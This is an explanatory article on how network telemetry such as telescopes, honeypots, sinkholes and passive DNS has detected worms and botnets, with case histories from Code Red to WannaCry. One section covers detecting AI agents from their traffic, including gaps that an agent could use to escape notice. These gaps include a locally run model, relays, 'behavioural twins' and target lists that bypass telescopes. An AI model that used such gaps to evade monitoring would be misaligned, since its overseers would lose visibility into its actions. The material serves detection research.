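# Internet Measurement and Network Telemetry as Detectors of Autonomous Activity: From Worms to AI Agents

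## How the internet can be watched from outside

Internet measurement is the study of how the internet behaves, using records that machines on it collect automatically. These records, called telemetry, include packets, traffic summaries, name lookups and server logs. Network operators gather telemetry to keep traffic moving and find faults, while universities, security firms and intelligence services gather it for their own purposes. Since about 2001, it has revealed worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help, and botnets, which are sets of compromised machines under one operator's control, as well as national shutdowns and intrusions that nobody had announced. AI systems can now carry out long series of actions on networked computers. Whether the same records would reveal an AI system acting on its own, or for someone who wanted to hide it,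 depends largely on where in the network the observer collects them.

### Addresses, routes, names and certificates

A machine sends and receives data through an IP address, a number that identifies it to the rest of the network. The data travels in packets, each carrying the sender's address, the destination's address and usually a port number, which indicates the service it is meant for (443 for encrypted web pages, for instance, and 23 for Telnet, an old remote login system). IPv4, the older but still very widely used version of the addressing system, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Organisations hold them in blocks, or prefixes. Engineers write a block's size as a number after a slash, and smaller numbers mean bigger blocks, so a /8 holds about 16.8 million addresses, a /16 holds 65,536 and a /24 holds 256. An address doesn't reliably identify a person, because a household or a whole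 office often shares one and providers move addresses from customer to customer.

The internet joins many separately run networks, which belong to internet providers, companies, universities and cloud services. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts their number at over 77,600 in March 2025. These networks use the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP, to share which addresses they can reach. A network announces its blocks of addresses, called prefixes, to its neighbours. Each neighbour picks the route it prefers, adds its own network number to the path and passes the announcement on to some of its own neighbours. BGP has no built-in check that a network holds the addresses it announces, so a false announcement can divert other people's traffic to the wrong place.

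The domain name system (DNS) translates between the names people use and numeric addresses. A computer sends a name to a resolver, usually run by its internet provider or a large public service. The resolver fetches the matching address from the servers responsible for that name and stores it for a while. The website then proves its identity with a certificate, a file in which an organisation that browsers trust confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to that domain name.

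### What encryption hides

TLS, the protocol behind most encrypted web traffic, hides the content of what the two ends of a connection send each other. Its current version, 1.3, also hides the certificate. TLS cannot hide the addresses, because routers need them to deliver the packets, and it leaves the time, number and approximate size of the packets visible.

Until recently the website's name was readable too, in the first message of the connection. In March 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, published a way to hide it in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026). The browser encrypts its real opening message and puts it inside an outer one that names only the hosting provider. Someone watching the line can see that a customer connected to a big hosting company, but not which of its sites they wanted. Rescorla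 and colleagues warn that this isn't enough by itself, because an unencrypted name lookup, or a server address that belongs to a single site, still reveals the name.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) recounts how researchers have used the size and timing of packets to work out which websites people visit, even over Tor, a network built for anonymity. When a chatbot streams its answer, packet sizes can also reveal the length of each fragment of text. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites an experiment in which Weiss and colleagues used those lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%. These are laboratory figures, and work on website traffic suggests that real network conditions and deliberate defences could lower them considerably.

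### The vantage points

A vantage point is the place in the network from which an observer collects data. Nine kinds matter for the history of detection.

| Vantage point | What it records | What it misses | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing collector | BGP announcements and withdrawals, with times and paths | The traffic itself; routes that never reach its neighbours | Address registries, universities |
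| Network telescope | Packets sent to unused addresses | Attacks on chosen targets; traffic between real machines | Universities, research networks |
| Active scanner | Which addresses answer a probe, and what they answer | Machines behind firewalls; changes between scans | Specialist companies, non-profits, universities |
| Honeypot | An intruder's login attempts, commands and files | Intruders who go elsewhere or recognise the decoy | Security firms, universities |
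| Sinkhole | Addresses of infected machines that call in, and when | Malware whose domains or addresses nobody has taken over | Security firms, domain registries, police |
| Passive DNS | Which names led to which addresses, and when | Usually, who looked them up; resolvers without a sensor | Commercial data firms, some CERTs (emergency response teams) |
| Certificate log | Certificates issued for public websites, with names and dates | Visits to the site; sites with private certificates or none | Browser makers, certificate authorities |
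| Flow records | Which addresses exchanged how much data, and when | Content; traffic that crosses other networks | Internet providers, exchange points, cloud companies |
| Server log | Requests to one server, with address and time | Events elsewhere; the true origin of a relayed request | The server's owner |

A routing collector joins BGP like any other network and records the routes its neighbours announce. The two big public collector projects are RouteViews at the University of Oregon and the Routing Information Service (RIS) of RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East. RIPE RIS's *Route collectors* lists 23 active machines, most at exchange points, the sites where networks interconnect, and many sponsored by the exchange itself. In May 2023, according to *Measuring Internet Routing from the Most Valuable Points* (2024), 1,526 routers fed RIS and 1,071 fed RouteViews,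 but only 32% of these passed on a roughly complete set of routes. A false route that spreads through only one part of the internet may reach none of these routers. *Is Crunching Public Data the Right Approach to Detect BGP Hijacks?* (2025) acknowledges this limit but still rates the two projects' archives as the most comprehensive public source on BGP.

A network telescope records traffic sent to a block of unused internet addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so whatever arrives is unsolicited. *Temporal Correlation of Internet Observatories and Outposts* (2022) lists the usual contents: scans for vulnerable machines, worms, typing mistakes, and "backscatter". Backscatter comes from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it fails. Some attackers put random false sender addresses on their packets, the victim replies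 to those addresses, and some of the replies reach the telescope. The best-known telescope belongs to CAIDA, a research centre at the University of California San Diego, which opens its data to vetted researchers. The telescope has shrunk to under 64% of its original size as addresses were sold or put to other uses.

A single telescope can record only a small part of the scanning on the internet. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (Kempen, Mok and colleagues, 2026) compared three telescopes over the same two weeks or so of April 2025: CAIDA's, with over ten million addresses; a little-known Dutch block of 65,536; and 336 single addresses rented from five cloud companies. Together they recorded about 941,000 scanning machines, but only 5,873 appeared in all three. Size explains some of this, since a thin random scan will easily miss 336 addresses. It is a weaker explanation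 for the roughly 6,800 scanners that only the rented addresses caught, because a scanner choosing targets at random should have hit the ten million far more often. These scanners were probably aiming at cloud customers and avoiding the empty blocks. They most often tried ports for encrypted web and mail services, while Telnet and ordinary web ports were the most common targets of scanners recorded only by CAIDA's telescope or only by the Dutch one. The telescopes used different thresholds for counting something as a scan, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

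A honeypot is a decoy that imitates a vulnerable service. It can record what an attacker does after the first connection, while a telescope that does not reply cannot. But the honeypot's replies also change the traffic it measures. In *Holoscope*, Sordello, Mellia and colleagues (2026) run sensors at ten organisations in Europe, Brazil and the United States. When they made a few addresses at two sites reply to incoming connections, daily traffic per address rose from about 10,000 flows to a peak of over 100,000, and one site drew about twice as much as the other with a similar set-up. Telescopes can monitor far more addresses without touching anybody's live system, which *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026) describes as both an ethical and a practical advantage.

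Active scanners probe very large numbers of addresses and record the replies. Companies such as Censys and Shodan, and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation, use this method to map exposed machines and often their software. Their probes also make up a fair part of the unsolicited traffic that other observers record. Kempen and colleagues logged about 5.9 million connection attempts from well-known scanners at their 336 cloud addresses.

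Sinkholes and passive DNS both work because malicious software has to find its operator. Infected machines often look up a domain name to reach their command server, which sends them instructions. In a sinkhole, defenders register that name first, or a registry or court hands it to them, and the infected machines report to the defenders' server instead. In passive DNS, which doesn't require control of the domain, sensors at many resolvers copy the answers they receive into a central database. Florian Weimer proposed this in 2004 as a defence against malware, according to *A Study of Newly Observed Hostnames and DNS Tunneling in the Wild* (2019). *Domain Name System Security and Privacy* (2020) describes one analysis that covered 26 billion lookups from more than 600 resolvers. The large database of the company Farsight leaves out the addresses of the people who made the lookups. *A Survey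 on Malicious Domains Detection through DNS Data Analysis* (2018) calls this a trade-off, because it protects individuals and makes sharing possible but removes the detail that would show which machines were infected.

Certificate logs are the most open of the nine. Under a system called certificate transparency, certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue to public, append-only logs. Anyone can search these logs for new domain names, sometimes before the site goes live.

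A flow record, like a line on an itemised phone bill, describes a connection without its contents. Operators often keep only a sample of these records, and outsiders seldom get access to them, partly because they show who communicates with whom. A server log covers only one machine, but encryption ends at that machine, so its owner can read and store the contents of each request.

### From an anomaly to a public finding

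Detection can mean noticing something unusual, identifying what it is, attributing it to someone, or making it public. An observer may succeed at one of these and fail at the next.

One of the sensors that Sordello and colleagues operate at the University of Brescia received three to four times as much traffic as the rest. The excess was visible on a graph, but they had to inspect the packets by hand to identify it as backscatter from DDoS attacks. They tentatively suggest that attackers who invent sender addresses may land on this sensor's block, by design or by accident, because its numbers resemble the range that home networks use internally. They could not identify the attackers from the backscatter, because it comes from the victims and carries the attacker's false address rather than the real one. Kempen and colleagues traced bursts of traffic at one cloud company to a single network,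 which supplied 41 to 74% of all packets there on the days it was active, but they never found out what the bursts were for.

Even when the source network is known, the machine that sent the packets may itself be a victim, controlled by somebody on another continent. Tying that machine to a person or a government usually takes evidence from outside the network data. What gets published depends on interests and permissions as much as on what is known. Sordello and colleagues share their traffic only under a non-disclosure agreement, and Kempen and colleagues note that cloud providers generally hesitate to release data about attacks on their networks.

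### What might give an AI agent away

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal. Canale and Soulis use a working definition with three conditions: the software connects to a language model, over the network or on the same machine; it runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions; and it has tools to act with, such as a command line or a browser. An ordinary script also acts, but a programmer set its steps in advance.

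An AI agent works in a loop, in which it sends a request to the model, waits for the reply, uses a tool, and sends the result back to the model. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that this loop produces distinctive patterns in metadata alone, and Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, measured how much those patterns disclose. They recorded 3,114 agent runs, some harmless and some involving cyberattacks, and trained 13 existing traffic classifiers to tell the two apart without reading the content or the addresses. All 13 passed 90% accuracy, but 189 of the 209 runs in the test were harmless, so a program that called every run harmless would also have scored 90%. Seven of the classifiers caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. Deep Fingerprinting caught 85% and raised a false alarm on about 1% of the harmless runs, though these figures are rough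 because the test included only 20 malicious runs. Attacks on websites stood out because the scanning crosses the network, while an agent writing malicious code produced much the same traffic as an agent writing any other code.

Canale and Soulis doubt that behaviour can distinguish an agent from a script. They argue that for any agent, one can build a "behavioural twin", the same program with the same timing and commands but connected to some other online service instead of a model. A detector that ignores the identity of the service must flag both or neither. In their small test on one workstation, two rules based only on processes and connections flagged every twin, while a detector that also checked connections against a list of known AI services flagged none. They grant that a more sophisticated behavioural test might do better, for example by detecting the streaming pattern of a model's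 replies or commands that run as soon as a reply ends.

So the most promising clue is the agent's traffic with its model. Li and colleagues also found that classifiers were better at identifying an agent's type of task from the model traffic alone than from all of its traffic together. Only some observers can record the model traffic. A telescope that receives a probe from an agent gets the same kind of packet that a script would send, and the exchange with the model takes place elsewhere. A network operator on the path can log the connection, unless the agent goes through a relay with an unfamiliar name. The model provider, the company that runs the model, can read the requests themselves, since they arrive at its servers. An agent whose model runs on the same machine sends no such requests over the network.

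## Code Red, Slammer and Witty: worms seen from unused addresses, 2001–2004

Between 2001 and 2004, the worms Code Red, Slammer and Witty each spread across the internet within hours or minutes. Researchers later learned much about them from network telescopes, which record traffic sent to unused addresses. All three worms chose their targets more or less at random, so some of their packets reached addresses that a telescope was monitoring.

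### The chance that a probe reaches the telescope

Suppose a telescope covers a share p of all IPv4 addresses, and an infected machine picks each target at random, independently of the last. A single probe (an attempt to contact an address) misses the telescope with probability 1 − p, and n probes all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one arrives is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

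A /8 telescope covers 1/256 of IPv4, so the first hit takes 256 probes on average. A machine sending 10 probes a second, roughly Code Red's rate, takes an average of 25.6 seconds to hit it. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004) calculate in *Network Telescopes* that half of such machines would be detected within 17.7 seconds, but that an observer would have to wait 4.9 minutes to be 99.999% sure of detecting a given one. Their figures for the same probe rate show that the waits become very long with smaller telescopes.

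| Telescope | Share of IPv4 | Average wait for the first probe | Wait for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| /8 | 1 in 256 | 25.6 seconds | 1.3 minutes |
| /16 | 1 in 65,536 | 1.8 hours | 5.5 hours |
| /24 | 1 in 16.8 million | 19.4 days | 58 days |
| One address | 1 in 4.3 billion | Over 13 years | Over 40 years |

These waits are for one particular infected machine. The first probe from a worm arrives sooner, because a hundred infected machines send a hundred times as many probes. Recognising the worm takes longer, since a single stray packet could have many other causes.

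### The growth curve

Random scanning also makes a worm's growth fairly predictable. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines, I(t) the number infected at time t, and r the number of probes each infected machine sends per second. There are 2^32 IPv4 addresses, so each infected machine finds vulnerable ones at a rate of β = rN/2^32 per second. Some of those already have the worm, which leaves

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

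The solution is the logistic curve that epidemiologists use for infectious diseases:

I(t) = N·e^(β(t−T)) / (1 + e^(β(t−T)))

Here T is the time when half of the vulnerable machines are infected. Early on, the number of infected machines doubles every 0.69/β seconds. Growth slows later because more and more probes land on machines that are already infected.

A telescope receives a share p of all probes, so researchers can divide its count by p to estimate the total for the whole internet. But *Network Telescopes* points out that this total depends only on the product of r, the probe rate per machine, and N, the number of machines, so it can't distinguish many slow machines from a few fast ones. Counting the senders' addresses does distinguish them, but it takes longer. At Code Red's speed, a /16 telescope would receive probes from fewer than 43% of the infected machines in an hour.

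### Code Red, July 2001

Code Red attacked Microsoft's IIS web server through a flaw that the security company eEye had published on 18 June 2001 and Microsoft had patched eight days later. The first version appeared on 12 July. It spread slowly because every copy started its random number generator from the same fixed value, or seed. The copies therefore all worked through the same list of addresses and mostly found machines that already had the worm or were immune.

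In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown describe how this mistake helped them trace the worm's origin. They were already recording traffic to a /8 network, where between 100 and 600 machines sent unsolicited web probes in any two-hour period, and they noticed a group that all probed the same 23 addresses. They regenerated the list from the worm's code and confirmed that those 23 addresses were on it. The first three machines to probe the telescope were not on the list, so the worm could not have reached them by itself. The researchers concluded that whoever released Code Red had broken into these three and planted it there. The machines appeared to be in Cambridge, Massachusetts; Atlanta; and Foshan, China, but their locations tell us very little about where the attacker was.

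At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, a corrected version, with a different seed on each machine, began to spread. It infected 359,104 machines in less than 14 hours, at a peak of about 2,000 a minute. To get these figures, Moore and colleagues merged records from the /8 and two /16 networks and counted a machine as infected once it had sent at least two web probes to addresses with no machine behind them. At 16:30 UTC, around the time the infection rate peaked, a campus router filter installed to relieve congestion from the worm cut off traffic to their main monitor. They then had to use sampled flow records from the router, and they don't know how long the peak lasted. The worm stopped spreading at midnight, as programmed.

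The logistic curve fits the shape of this outbreak well but predicts its speed less reliably. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes. With 360,000 vulnerable machines, the equation gives about 12.5 minutes at the 11 probes a second that the Code Red researchers observed, and about 23 minutes at the 6 a second given in the slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*. Repeated packets to addresses that never answered may explain part of the gap, since they raise the apparent probe rate without reaching any new machine.

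Infected machines are also hard to count by address. Code Red started again on 1 August, and over the two weeks from 2 August the telescope recorded two million infected addresses, but never more than about 143,000 in any ten minutes. Most of the difference probably came from providers reassigning addresses, which caused the same machine to be counted more than once. Shared addresses lower the count, because several machines appear as one. Moore and colleagues conclude that the number of addresses does not accurately measure a worm's spread over periods longer than 24 hours.

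The researchers also tested 10,000 randomly chosen machines from the July list every day to measure how people responded. News outlets had covered the worm heavily and warned that it would return on 1 August, but only 32% of the machines had the patch when it did. The figure rose to 64% after the second outbreak began.

### Slammer, January 2003

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began attacking Microsoft's SQL Server database software just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. The worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no answer, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its network link allowed, whereas Code Red had to open a connection to each target and wait for an answer before sending its code. Moore and colleagues estimate that each infected machine sent an average of about 4,000 probes a second in the early phase, and the fastest machine they observed sent 26,000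 a second.

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* reports that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds for roughly the first 40 seconds. With 75,000 vulnerable machines and 4,000 probes a second from each infected machine, the growth equation gives a doubling time of 9.9 seconds, a closer match than it gave for Code Red. After about three minutes the worm was sending more than 55 million probes a second, and its growth then slowed because networks had no capacity left. It infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

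The researchers based these estimates on monitors covering only 1/16,384 of the address space, spread over several sites. Their best record of the opening minutes came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, where data collection failed after two minutes and 40 seconds. They logged 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, but nobody found the first infected machine. The true number of infected addresses was certainly higher, because errors in Slammer's random number generator confined each copy to a limited cycle of addresses, and some cycles included no monitored addresses.

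Many sites reacted quickly, blocking the port that Slammer used within an hour, which was easy because little else of importance used it. But the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine long before the earliest filters were in place, so they relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread. The patch, available since the previous summer, would have prevented infection. Slammer carried no destructive code, but its traffic disrupted part of Bank of America's cash machine network and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could act fast enough against such a worm.

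Even the detection was only a partial success. Slammer was easy to notice because it kept scanning at full speed when it had almost nothing left to infect. Moore and colleagues think that if it had stopped after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and many of the compromised machines might never have been found.

### Witty, March 2004

Witty infected more than 12,000 machines in 75 minutes on 20 March 2004. It attacked security products made by Internet Security Systems, and after every 20,000 packets it tried to overwrite a random part of one of the machine's disks. *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) used recordings from two /8 telescopes, one of which kept only a tenth of what it received, to work out much of what the infected machines had done elsewhere.

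They could do so because computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed rule. Witty's rule was

X(i+1) = (214,013 × X(i) + 2,531,011) mod 2^32

so each number determines the next one, and the rule also runs backwards. To build a target address, Witty joined the first 16 bits of one number to the first 16 bits of the next. It took the destination port from the first 16 bits of a third. Every packet that reached a telescope therefore contained the top halves of three successive numbers. The missing half of the first number could have only 65,536 values, few enough to try them all. For each value the researchers computed the next two numbers and compared them with the packet, and in their experiments exactly one value always fitted. A single packet was enough to recover the state of the generator on the machine that had sent it, and from there they could work out that machine's other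 packets.

This gave Kumar and colleagues details that no telescope records directly. Each time Witty opened a disk, it took a new seed from the number of milliseconds since the machine had started, so they could work out from the seeds when each machine had last booted, and from the pattern of successes how many disks it had. They could estimate the speed of a machine's connection by comparing the packets it must have sent with those that arrived. They also found that the telescopes' incoming links had dropped packets during the outbreak, which made earlier estimates of the worm's scanning rate too low. Because of how Witty joined two numbers to form an address, it could never generate about 10% of addresses.

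The same analysis identified one machine that had very likely launched the worm. Errata Security (2014), a security blog, adds that this machine's packets were only 647 bytes long, whereas every genuine copy of Witty padded its packets to at least 768 bytes. The machine was presumably running a separate program to launch the worm.

The identity of the first victims is still disputed. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the attacker had deliberately targeted a US military base, because infections jumped at the very start, some early victims had addresses that the worm could not generate, and most of the early victims were in a block belonging to Fort Huachuca, an Army base in Arizona. Errata Security explains all three facts differently. The vulnerable software also ran on sensors that inspect traffic to large blocks of addresses, and a packet sent to any address in a block could infect its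 sensor. The telescope formula applies to such a sensor, with p as the share of addresses it watches, so sensors on big blocks would have been infected almost at once. According to Errata Security, Fort Huachuca managed sensors for the Army across the country.

The evidence for this is the padding in the worm's packets. When an infected machine sent a packet longer than the one it had received, it filled the extra space with whatever was in its memory. The machines infected directly by the 647-byte launch packets had to add at least 121 bytes this way, and all later copies inherited those bytes. A list of a hundred targets should have produced about a hundred different versions of those bytes, but Errata Security found only two. That makes a long target list unlikely, and anyone with full packet recordings can check the count. A very short list is still possible, since both of the first victims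 were in the Army's block, and the blog's figure for how much address space the military's sensors watched is a guess.

If the blog is right, the telescope recorded its first Witty packet only after the worm had spread through several generations, because the vulnerable sensors together monitored far more of the address space than the telescope did.

### Where telescopes are blind

The detection formula assumes that the program chooses its targets uniformly from all IPv4 addresses. If it doesn't, p is no longer the telescope's share of the address space and can fall to zero.

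A worm that starts with a complete list of vulnerable machines has no reason to contact an unused address. Stuart Staniford, Vern Paxson and Nicholas Weaver described such a "flash worm" in 2002, before Slammer. They predicted on theoretical grounds that it could infect its targets "in tens of seconds", in a passage quoted by IT World Canada. The worm's author might have to scan to compile the list, but could do so months earlier, and the scanning would look like anybody else's. Mirai, a botnet of 2016, still scanned at random, but an attacker today, or an AI agent, could look up exposed machines in a service such as Censys or Shodan.

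Even a mild preference for some addresses weakens the signal. CodeRedII, an unrelated worm of August 2001 that used the same flaw as Code Red, sent only one probe in eight to a completely random address. It aimed the rest at addresses close to the infected machine's own, where similar software was more likely to be running. For a /8 telescope with no infected machines nearby, that cuts p from 1/256 to 1/2,048 and raises the average wait at 10 probes a second from 26 seconds to almost three and a half minutes. Moore and colleagues saw no change in the probe rate they measured when CodeRedII began to spread. They weren't recording the contents of packets, so they couldn't tell its probes from Code Red's. CodeRedII was also more dangerous than Code Red because it left a back door that let anyone run programs on the infected machine.

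A slow scanner still reaches a telescope eventually, because the formula depends on the number of probes and not on how fast they are sent. A machine that sends one random probe an hour reaches a /8 telescope after 256 hours on average, or nearly 11 days. But that single packet is hard to pick out among the stray packets from other sources. A program that needs only ten random probes to find what it wants has less than a 4% chance of reaching a /8 telescope at all.

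A worm can also avoid scanning by spreading through existing contacts. It could pass from an infected web server to visitors' browsers and then to the next vulnerable server they visit, or it could use the addresses and passwords stored on each machine. Every packet then goes to a real machine that the sender had some reason to contact, so a telescope receives nothing. Even someone with flow records for the whole network would see mostly traffic between machines that had communicated before.

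The telescopes have also shrunk. *Through a Smaller Lens*, by Degen, Kempen and colleagues, reports that CAIDA's now covers 0.254% of IPv4 and that the one run by Merit, a research network in Michigan, lost 96% of its addresses in ten years. For a worm like Code Red, CAIDA's loss would hardly matter, since the average wait for a probe from an infected machine would rise from 26 seconds to 39. Scanners that avoid large unused blocks are a bigger concern. When Degen and colleagues compared blocks of equal size in April 2025, CAIDA's addresses received traffic from at least 19.9% fewer sources than those of Merit and a Dutch telescope. A telescope made of many small, scattered blocks is harder to avoid, but its operators have to synchronise clocks and pool data from every site.

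The method fails more fundamentally in IPv6, the newer version of the addressing system, because a worm that scanned at random would find practically nothing to infect, and a telescope would have no outbreak to record. IPv6 has 2^128 addresses, and a single standard subnet has 2^64. At Slammer's peak rate, all its infected machines together would need more than 10,000 years to try every address in one such subnet. Degen and colleagues note that the scanners that do reach IPv6 telescopes choose blocks from public data. A worm would similarly have to find its victims through published records, prepared lists or existing contacts, which would seldom lead it to an unused address.

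## Conficker and WannaCry: sinkholes and the bodies that pass on warnings

Conficker, a worm that attacked Microsoft Windows from November 2008, showed up on a telescope within hours. For most of 20 November, the research institute SRI International recorded about 3,000 infected machines an hour probing its unused addresses, barely more than older worms produced every day. The number began to climb at 6 pm and reached 115,000 an hour by 9 the next morning. Unlike Code Red, Slammer and Witty, Conficker also contacted its author for instructions. Defenders used those contacts to count infected machines and to keep the author from reaching them, but they found it much harder to get anyone to clean the machines.

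### A new list of names every day

Earlier botnets usually contacted a few dozen fixed domain names, and defenders had become good at blocking them. Conficker instead worked out a fresh list each day:

1. The infected machine fed the current date into a formula, so every copy of the same version produced the same list that day.
2. The formula gave 250 meaningless names, ending in .com, .net, .org, .info or .biz.
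3. Every three hours the machine tried to contact the names on the list and asked any server that answered for new code.
4. It ran the code only if it carried the author's cryptographic signature.

The worm's author could reach the whole botnet by registering just one of the 250 names, so defenders had to control all of them. Every copy of the worm contained the formula, and researchers extracted it and used it to generate the lists for future dates. They could then register the names first and point them at a sinkhole. This let them listen to the infected machines, but the signature check prevented them from sending commands.

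In late 2008 the security firm FireEye had already tried registering the domains of Srizbi, a spam botnet, and kept its operators out for about two weeks before the cost became too high. Conficker's second version, released on 29 December, added 250 names a day and three more top-level domains. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) puts the price of registering 500 names at thousands of dollars a day, with no foreseeable end.

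The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, describes how the defenders avoided that bill. In January 2009 Microsoft asked Neustar, the company running .biz, to block the names. Neustar asked ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, to waive its registration fees. ICANN agreed, though it had never received such a request. Registries, security firms and researchers met in Atlanta in early February and formed the Conficker Working Group. When they announced it on 12 February, they already held every name for the next ten days.

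### Fifty thousand names

The author responded within weeks. Conficker C, which researchers identified in late February 2009, would generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April. Each machine would try only 500 of them, so any particular name had a 1% chance of being among a machine's attempts that day. If the author held k of the day's names, the chance that a given machine would try at least one was

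P = 1 − 0.99^k

The author could expect to reach 1% of the machines in a day with one name and 63% with 100 names. Missing a single name therefore mattered less than before, when every machine worked from the same 250 names, but a registry's refusal to help mattered a great deal. The names were spread over about 110 domain endings, most belonging to countries, such as .in for India. If the spread was even, each registry had about 450 of the day's names, enough for the author to reach 99% of the machines.

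The group had less than three weeks to enlist registries in over 100 countries. According to SecurityWeek, most country registries have no formal relationship with ICANN and follow local law. Some wanted a court order before blocking a name that somebody already owned, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The vast majority eventually cooperated. China had quickly agreed to block the .cn names in the earlier lists, even taking over names that other people had registered, but it ran its own sinkhole for them. Sharing the sinkhole's data with the United States became a point of conflict.

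The work was error-prone, and on 10 and 17 March the group failed to register two names from the older lists, and more machines fetched version C. In all, nearly a million machines upgraded to it. The lists also contained names that belonged to real businesses. Southwest Airlines owned one that millions of machines would have contacted on 13 March, and the airline pointed it at the group's sinkhole.

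The group blocked all of the names on 1 April, and nothing happened. A week later the author still managed to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on machines with version C, which could pass code directly to one another. The Rendon Group nonetheless judge the effort a success, because the author never regained control of the millions of machines that still had the first two versions. They based this on interviews with 15 of the group's members, who also reviewed the draft, so the verdict is largely the members' own. The author has never been publicly identified, and why they did so little with such a large botnet remains unclear. They may have been blocked, frightened off by the publicity, or uninterested in doing more.

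### Why a sinkhole counts addresses

A sinkhole records the source address of each contact, so shared and reassigned addresses distort its count of infections, as they did with Code Red.

Forty infected computers in an office might share one address, while ten infected home computers might each get a new address from their provider every day.

| | Infected machines | Addresses in one day | Addresses in seven days |
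|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Homes | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Total | 50 | 11 | 71 |

The sinkhole's operator would report 11 addresses after a day or 71 after a week, and neither figure is close to 50. The error also varies by place. A country where providers put thousands of customers behind one address will seem to have fewer infected machines than it does.

These problems left a wide margin of error in estimates of Conficker's size. A year after the outbreak, the group recorded about six million addresses with the first two versions and estimated that these represented between five and 13 million machines, or 0.8 to 2.2 machines per address. Some malware sends a unique identifier with each contact, which allows a better count, though a copied or reinstalled system can still distort it.

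### WannaCry, May 2017

WannaCry spread on 12 May 2017 through another flaw in Windows, encrypting each victim's files and demanding payment. Before encrypting anything, it requested a web page at one long, meaningless domain name, and it continued only if no server answered.

Nobody had registered that name. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at the security firm Kryptos Logic, noticed it in the code a few hours into the outbreak and registered it for about ten dollars, intending to count infections as defenders had with Conficker. He didn't know that the worm would quit if it got a reply from that address. Once his sinkhole began to respond, new copies that could reach it didn't encrypt files or spread. Hutchins later suggested that the check was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis, since test laboratories often answer every web request a program makes.

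The domain could not help machines that WannaCry had already encrypted, or those that had no direct connection to the internet. The defenders also had to keep the domain working, because dormant copies would have become active again if its server had gone offline. Attackers soon tried to flood the server with traffic.

The sinkhole's records also gave a misleading picture of the damage. Machines encrypted before the domain was registered left no record there, while those that contacted it afterwards had usually avoided encryption. Britain's National Audit Office reported in its 2017 investigation of the health service that the attack had affected 81 hospital and other trusts in England. Officials found another 21 that had contacted the domain but had not been locked out of any machine. The worm might have reached them after the domain was live, or their security staff might have been testing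 the connection.

The contacts showed that an infection can persist long after news coverage of it ends. In December 2018, 19 months after the outbreak, Kryptos Logic counted more than 17 million contacts in one week from over 630,000 addresses in 194 countries, an average of about 27 per address. They came from machines where WannaCry was still starting up and then stopping, mostly without the owner's knowledge.

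### From the sinkhole to the victim

The operator of a sinkhole knows that a machine at a certain address is infected, but usually doesn't know who owns it. The machine's internet provider knows or can find out. The Shadowserver Foundation, which helped to organise the Conficker group, exists largely to pass warnings from sinkhole operators to internet providers.

Suppose an infected computer in Portugal contacts a sinkhole at 14:03. Shadowserver looks up the address's network and country. Its next daily report to that network lists the address, the time and the name of the malware. Portugal's national computer emergency response team (CERT) can receive the same entry, along with all the others for the country, and forward it to providers that haven't signed up for the reports themselves. The provider searches its records for the customer who was using that address at 14:03. If many customers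 share the address, the provider may also need the connection's port number. It then writes to or telephones the customer, who has to believe the message and clean the computer.

Shadowserver (2026) reports that it serves more than 10,000 organisations free of charge, including 201 national response teams in 175 countries and territories. It sinkholes hundreds of botnets and scans the whole of IPv4 many times a day. It also issues one-off reports when investigators obtain a large set of records. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* describes one drawn from databases covering over 525,000 infections with Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords and other data.

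Response teams that need to send a warning abroad outside these reports often find one another through FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. Response teams set it up in 1990, after two early worms showed how poorly they coordinated. FIRST has several hundred member teams from governments, companies and universities. It vets new members and keeps a directory, so that a team in one country can quickly reach a trustworthy person in another.

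FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that limit how far a recipient may pass a warning on:

- **Red** restricts it to the people who received it directly.
- **Amber+strict** allows sharing inside the recipient's organisation with those who need to know.
- **Amber** adds the organisation's clients.
- **Green** opens it to other defenders but not to the public.
- **Clear** sets no limit.

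The labels are a convention and have no legal force of their own, but a team that ignores them will soon stop receiving warnings. They encourage companies to share information they would otherwise withhold. They also mean that hundreds of specialists can know about an attack for months without the public hearing about it.

### How many act, and who pays

The number of recipients of sinkhole data is a poor measure of how many machines get cleaned. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009) notes that several internet providers used the data to identify infected computers. But the Working Group considered its failure to clean up the botnet its biggest failure, and a year after the outbreak the number of machines infected with the first two versions had levelled off but not fallen.

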